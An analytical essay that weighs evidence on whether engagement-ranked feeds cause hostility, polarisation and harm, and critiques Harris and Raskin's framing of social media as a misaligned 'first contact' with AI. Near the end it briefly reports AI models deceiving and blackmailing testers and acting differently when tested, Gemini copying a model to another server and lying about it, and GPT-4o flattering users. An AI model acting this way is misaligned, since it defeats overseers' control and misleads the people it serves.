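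They designed their experiment to make that separation. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary), and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made users feel slightly worse about those opponents.

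Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore seems to be a passable proxy for what people say they want from Twitter in general, but a poor one when the tweets are political.

Asking users what they want would not be enough to remove the hostility. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets by opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

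Other findings fit less well with a constant pull towards crazytown. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies of YouTube, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking on X in 2023 raised the share of posts from political activists by 6 percentage points and cut the share from news outlets by more than 15, but entertainment gained most, at 9 points. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

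### Effects on political views

Piccardi and colleagues also tested whether hostile posts change people's feelings. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their X feeds for a week. A language model flagged posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for political violence. For some participants, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, these participants ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group. Participants shown extra hostile posts ended it 2.5 degrees colder than a separate control group.

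The researchers equate each change with about three years of the recent trend in American partisan dislike. That is a lot for one week, but the true effect of removing hostile posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. The experiment shows that the content of a feed can affect polarisation, but not how much polarisation engagement ranking causes, because the control groups used X's ranked feed too.

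For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They did not come to dislike the other party more. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these views.

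This asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking stopped. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which is not the default on X.

This result changes how to read the best-known evidence against Harris. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Switching ranking off for a few months may come too late to undo the effects it has already had. If so, the 2020 study does not refute the claim that ranking can change political opinions. The claim about polarisation gets less support, because Gauthier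 and colleagues found no such effect even when they switched ranking on. Mineo reports that Australia has proposed letting users opt out of recommendation algorithms. For the same reason, an opt-out would probably do more for new users than for those who have already chosen whom to follow from a ranked feed.

Other trials tested the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. In one, which Gauthier and colleagues summarise, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Deactivation removes friends' posts, groups, news and advertisements along with the ranking, so these trials are stronger evidence against using Facebook than against how it orders posts.

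The experiments are also relevant to Harris's claim that hostility persists because it is profitable. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they removed most hostile posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative algorithms on 9,386 people over six months and, according to its subtitle, reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". If that holds generally, companies could make feeds less hostile at little cost, and competition for attention would explain less of the harm than Harris believes. But Piccardi's experiment was smaller and could have missed a commercially important drop in engagement. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group.

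### Mental health

The evidence on wellbeing was weaker than the film implied. Wiblin told Harris that the estimated effects of social media seemed to have moved closer to zero as studies improved. Harris deferred to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who appears in the film and had responded to more sceptical work by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. Harris said that girls aged 10 to 14 stood out in the data. The film reported that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls of that age had risen by 189 per cent since 2009. The increase is serious and roughly coincides with the spread of social media, but the trend alone doesn't show that social media caused it. Harris added that so many people would not have watched the film unless they recognised their own experience in it, which may be true but is little evidence of what causes depression.

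Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of ranking on wellbeing. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, by about 4 or 5 points out of 100, but no difference remained at the end of the study. We can infer little about teenagers from either result, because Piccardi's participants were all adults and Gauthier's were about 50 on average.

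Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers' use of technology at Harvard, told Mineo that their feeds reflect their interests back like "fun house mirrors". One 16-year-old described a feed that made it seem normal to marry at 18 and have children by 20. Ranking could plausibly distort a teenager's idea of ordinary life in this way, but an interview cannot show how often this leads to depression.

### Do the harms reinforce one another?

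Harris offered the senators evidence for some of the separate harms, but little for the links between them. The usual experiments cannot supply that evidence, because they change a few thousand people's feeds and leave everyone else's alone. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, they miss any effect that ranking has on what people write. Harris gave Wiblin an example of this effect. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to reward interaction among friends, several European political parties complained that their policy papers were reaching fewer people while their polarising posts did better. If a party responded by writing more attacks, even people with chronological feeds would see them.

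The null results therefore limit how large the direct effect of ranking on individual users can be, but its effect on public debate remains largely unmeasured. The best-documented feedback loop so far is on X. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched to it. This loop works through the accounts a person follows, and nobody has shown a comparable one linking attention spans, loneliness and belief across a society.

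## Social media as "first contact" with AI

In 2023 Harris and Raskin built on their account of ranked feeds and began calling social media society's "first contact" with AI, meaning its encounter with software that selects what other people have made. "Second contact" is the encounter with generative AI, which makes text, images, speech and computer code. Raskin calls these two kinds of AI "curation AI" and "creation AI". They say humanity lost the first encounter to a very simple system and is now entering the second, in which the systems are far stronger and a similar commercial race is driving their development.

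### The "runaway AI" of 2017

Harris had already compared feeds to dangerous AI in 2017. In *The End Game of AI*, a clip from his talk at Stanford on 11 May that year, he reminded the students of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI has no malice, but its goal gives it no reason to spare anything else, so it turns the whole world into paperclips. Researchers use the example to show how a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous when a capable system pursues it without limit. Harris said that while they worried about building such an AI, "we already built a runaway AI" that was steering the thoughts of two billion people. He said people hadn't noticed because companies called it a news feed or recommended videos.

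Harris compared the system to a chess program. He said that once a program beats Garry Kasparov it "doesn't unbeat" him, and that companies had now set the same kind of program against the user's mind. Each click brings in attention and therefore money, which pays for more computing power and improves the next prediction. This loop is a fair description of the business, but the chess comparison, like the voodoo doll, exaggerates how well the system predicts.

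In another clip from the talk, *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), Harris already used the word "misalignment". He applied it to companies, which he described as robots that people built to maximise profit and that have no choice but to do so.

In his 2019 talk on human downgrading, Harris said that everyone was watching for the moment when technology would surpass human strengths and take people's jobs, and had missed an earlier moment, when it overwhelmed human weaknesses. If he is right, an AI could do great damage without being very intelligent.

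### The AI Dilemma

Harris had not been following AI research closely when people inside AI companies called him and Raskin in January 2023. He recalled on the podcast *The Great Simplification* in March 2026 that the callers warned of a leap in capability, which turned out to be GPT-4, and of an out-of-control race between companies. They wanted him to alert Washington and the public. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* dates the calls to the spring of 2023, but January fits better because Harris and Raskin say they interviewed about a hundred people before presenting their conclusions on 9 March.

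In that presentation, also called *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin introduced the terms "first contact" and "second contact". They said that engineers trying only to maximise engagement had unintentionally produced addiction, polarisation and a "breakdown of democracy". By the time people understood this, elections, journalism and children's friendships depended on the platforms, a condition Harris and Raskin call entanglement. They wanted action on generative AI before the same thing happened. They asked companies to slow its public release, but not research, and proposed that developers check who gets access to a model and accept liability for what it does.

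OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later. On 24 March, as Fortune (2023) reported, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023) in the *New York Times*. They wrote that social media was the first contact between AI and humanity, "and humanity lost". They saw reason to expect worse from the second contact because law, religion, money and friendship all depend on language. A social media feed could only choose among things people had written, whereas the new systems can write.

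The comparison has changed little since. In an interview published in December 2023 by proto.life, an online magazine, Raskin called curation AI "misaligned with what was best for humanity". According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Harris told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in November 2025 that social media had been "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". Both men called it a "baby AI" in 2026, Harris on The Great Simplification and Raskin in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*.

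The diagnosis was therefore nearly six years old when they presented it as a lesson about generative AI. In 2017 Harris used a fear about future AI to explain what was wrong with social media, and from 2023 he reversed the comparison, using social media to explain what might go wrong with future AI.

### The argument and the three rules

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The ranking systems behind social media are a form of AI.
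2. Their objective, engagement, departed from people's interests.
3. The pursuit of engagement did great harm.
4. A similar race now drives generative AI, which is much more powerful.
5. People should therefore expect greater harm, unless the incentives change.

Raskin supports the last two steps with three rules of technology. He says that a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities, that it starts a race if it confers power, and that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it. To illustrate the first rule, he says nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras made it easy to photograph strangers, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis then had to devise one.

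The other two rules are too sweeping as he states them. Makers of spreadsheets raced to sell a product that gave businesses considerable power, and no tragedy followed. In the proto.life interview, Raskin added a condition that makes the third rule more plausible: competitors look for something valuable that no law protects and use it up. On this view, attention was unprotected in the 2000s, as the ozone layer was when manufacturers chose their refrigerants. With that condition, the rule applies to generative AI only if someone can identify what the companies are using up.

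### Whether social media came first

The claim that ranking systems are AI is the easiest to accept, because they learn from data to predict behaviour and computer scientists classed them as AI long before 2023. The claim that they were the "first" contact is more doubtful. Banks were using machine learning to detect card fraud in the 1990s, and email providers were using it to filter spam before Facebook had a news feed. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (2024), an article for *The Economist*, Harris wrote more carefully of "our first large-scale contact with AI". Even that is debatable, since spam filters and search engines also reached huge numbers of people.

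This objection matters because Harris and Raskin are using one case to predict another, not only telling history. Spam filters sometimes block an important message, but hardly anyone would say that humanity lost to them. If spam filters had counted as first contact, the precedent would look encouraging. It is more useful to ask which of these earlier systems generative AI most resembles, and that depends on the systems' objectives and their owners' incentives.

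### Misaligned with whom?

"Misaligned" can describe a conflict with the company that runs a system, with its users, or with society. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit distinguished direct from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a year before *The AI Dilemma*. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It is socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a man named Mark has a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network. He learns that it is increasing polarisation and does not change it. The model is directly aligned because it does what Mark asked, but it is not socially aligned.

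The most serious objection to treating feeds as a case of AI out of control is that an engagement-maximising feed mostly served its owner. The failure was in the arrangement that let the owner profit at other people's expense. The remedies also differ, as Korinek and Balwit look to better engineering for direct misalignment and to laws, norms and markets for social misalignment.

Harris can accept most of this. He was calling corporations profit-maximising robots in 2017, and on The Great Simplification he said the feeds were misaligned with young people's mental health and with what democratic societies need from their flow of information. The liability law he proposed in *The Economist* is a remedy for these social failures. But he keeps using "runaway" and "went rogue", which describe a machine that has escaped its owner, for feeds that their owners still controlled.

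However, the owners did not always get what they wanted. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognised failures of alignment in recommender systems. Companies rewarded clicks and got misleading headlines. They then added measures such as time spent on the page, and later trained software on examples people had labelled as clickbait. These fixes worked fairly well, but Stray and colleagues warn that replacing clicks with time spent may also replace clickbait with addiction. Facebook had a similar problem with its 2018 change, which European parties said favoured their polarising posts. The company had adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for wellbeing, and if it sincerely wanted wellbeing, the change failed to serve the company's goals as well as society's.

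The evidence that social media is misaligned with its users is suggestive. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues used a language model to label posts on people's own Twitter feeds according to 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and pleasure. Participants chose how much weight to give each value, and the software re-sorted their feeds by those weights. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the platform's, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

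So engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose when asked. But they wouldn't necessarily be happier with a feed based on those values. A nurse who values caring above everything may not want to read about it after a shift, and Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred Twitter's ranking to a chronological one. People can want both what they say they value and what they engage with, but the ranking system learns only from their behavior.

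### Planning and the off switch

Feeds also did not plan ahead or resist being switched off, the two features that make the imagined paperclip maximiser frightening. The maximiser resists because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. A typical ranking system scores the available posts and sorts them. Engineers change the weights whenever the company tells them to, and nothing in the software prevented Meta from replacing ranking with a chronological feed for the participants in its 2020 experiment.

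Harris had a reply to this in 2017. He said that stopping the runaway AI would mean shutting down Facebook, which its directors could physically do but wouldn't because of the consequences. This is a good point about Facebook, and entanglement extends it to everyone who has come to depend on the platform. But it describes a business that people are unwilling to close, which is a different problem from a machine they are unable to stop.

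According to Computing's *Social media*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his BBC Reith Lectures that a content-selection algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which in this case is the user's mind. Predictable users are easier to satisfy with the next item, so a system designed to maximize clicks does better if it makes people more predictable, perhaps by making their opinions more extreme. This is a stronger claim than Harris's usual one, that companies exploit weaknesses people already have. In Russell's account, the algorithm gives people new preferences without anyone at the company asking for it, which would be a failure of control.

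Whether a recommender system learns to make its users more predictable depends on how it is trained. A system rewarded only for a user's response to the next post has no incentive to make her more predictable next month, although it may change her by accident. A system trained on long-term rewards could learn the strategy Russell describes. Facebook has experimented with that type of training for notifications. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported work by Russell, Micah Carroll and others which found that certain recommender systems act to shift users' preferences. But that work used simulated users, and examples of radicalised viewers cannot show whether a live system learned to radicalise them.

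Another simulation suggests that a bad objective does not always lead to a bad result. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), Carvalho trained recommenders in a toy society to keep users coming back. These recommenders generally, "but not always", left the society worse off than recommenders with better-aligned goals did.

Harris and Raskin now cite examples of AI that does seem to evade control. Harris said on The Great Simplification that models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests, and behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Raskin described an experiment on Masters of Scale in which Google's Gemini was told to tidy up a computer's files, but copied a smaller AI model to another server and then lied about it. These examples are better grounds for concern about control than anything a news feed has done, and they would be just as worrying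 if social media had never existed.

### How much harm, and whose doing

The evidence is most mixed for the claim that engagement-seeking did great harm. Ranking can increase hostility and shift political views, but the experiments do not show that it broke democracy or caused a generation's depression, as Harris and Raskin say it did. The effects also depended on how people responded to the ranking systems, so a company that changes its algorithm changes only one part of the process. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* compares platforms to road networks, where adding a road can slow all the traffic because drivers change their routes. American politicians, for example, became less civil after they learned that incivility got attention.

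Raskin overstated how much the early warnings had predicted when he told Masters of Scale that "pretty much everything" he and Harris had predicted from 2013 and 2014 had come true. Harris's 2013 slides were about distraction, interruptions and compulsive checking. He developed the case about polarisation and democracy later, when much of what it described was already under way. He deserves credit for seeing early that incentives would matter, but the argument about generative AI relies on the pair's record of prediction, which is weaker than Raskin suggested.

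### Whether chatbots inherited the incentive

In *The AI Dilemma*, Raskin predicted that the race for attention would become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot became a person's closest companion. He and Harris cited Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, and Snapchat, which had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' lists of friends. Posing as a 13-year-old, Raskin told Snapchat's chatbot about a trip with a much older man, and it responded with encouragement. This frightening failure is evidence of a rushed release, but nothing in it suggests that the chatbot was designed to prolong the conversation.

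Technically, the two contacts have less in common than their names suggest. In the same talk, Harris conceded that the new AI is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers, and neither step requires a measure of engagement. Most of the dangers he then listed, including voice-cloning scams, blackmail and automated hacking, come from people using the system to do harm, and a perfectly obedient model would make some of them worse.

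The comparison depends on the companies' incentives, which Harris and Raskin have described in several ways. Raskin told proto.life that "the thing that is being exploited is still our attention". In 2024 Harris emphasised the pressure to be first to market. By November 2025 he was telling Bartlett that the companies "are not racing to provide a chatbot to users", because their real aim is an AI that can replace human labour. A company can have all three motives, but the history of social media is evidence mainly about the pursuit of attention. A business that pays for an AI to write software wants the job finished with as little of anyone's attention as possible.

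Subscriptions also weaken the link. A chatbot maker that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every answer, so a subscriber who chats all evening costs it more than one who asks a single question. The reply is that the company needs subscribers to renew, and a habit or an attachment makes renewal more likely. This applies most strongly to companion apps, which sell the relationship itself and may lose a lonely user who makes friends elsewhere.

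Part of the old problem appears to have carried over. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained that making more use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had weakened the safeguards against flattery. A thumbs-up is a proxy objective much like a click, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so a company can repeat the error of social media feeds without relying on advertising. But OpenAI did not want this result and had a reason to correct it quickly.

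The incentive Raskin described now exists in part of the industry, alongside competing incentives. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Early in 2026 OpenAI started testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions in the United States, and said they would not affect the answers. A company that makes money from advertising has a reason to lengthen conversations that one charging a flat fee does not. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. Neither the advertising nor the inquiry shows that a company has trained a chatbot to keep people talking.

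### What the race leaves out

In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, a blog post from April 2023, the sociologist Mark Carrigan criticised the two men for discussing a race between technology companies without discussing the sector's political economy, an omission he called "rather impressive". He meant that they leave out who owns the companies, who finances them and who gains. He still found a lot of value in the talk, especially its attention to intimacy.

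The criticism is a little unfair, since the presentation did blame the pursuit of profit and market dominance, but it shows that some people won, which the phrase "humanity lost" conceals. Social media made its founders and shareholders extremely rich, and they had both the means and the motive to resist regulation. In 2023, Harris and Raskin called for a televised discussion between the heads of the AI companies and safety experts, hoping, roughly, that a clear warning would bring the parties together. A warning might be enough if everyone stood to lose, but someone has to compel the parties that expect to win.

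Harris has moved partway towards this view. In his 2024 article, he described intense, well-funded lobbying by AI companies and asked governments to expose these companies to serious financial losses. By March 2026, he was warning that a handful of companies could collect the wages of everyone their systems replace.

No calculation supports Raskin's forecast that generative AI will magnify the problems of social media "10 times, 100 times, 1,000 times." More capable systems can do more harm, but they can also do more good, and we cannot infer the ratio from the history of social media feeds. Harris made a better argument for caution on The Great Simplification when he said that AI's benefits do not cancel its dangers. An AI that cures cancer would not stop another from attacking a power grid, but a large enough disaster could deprive people of the cure.
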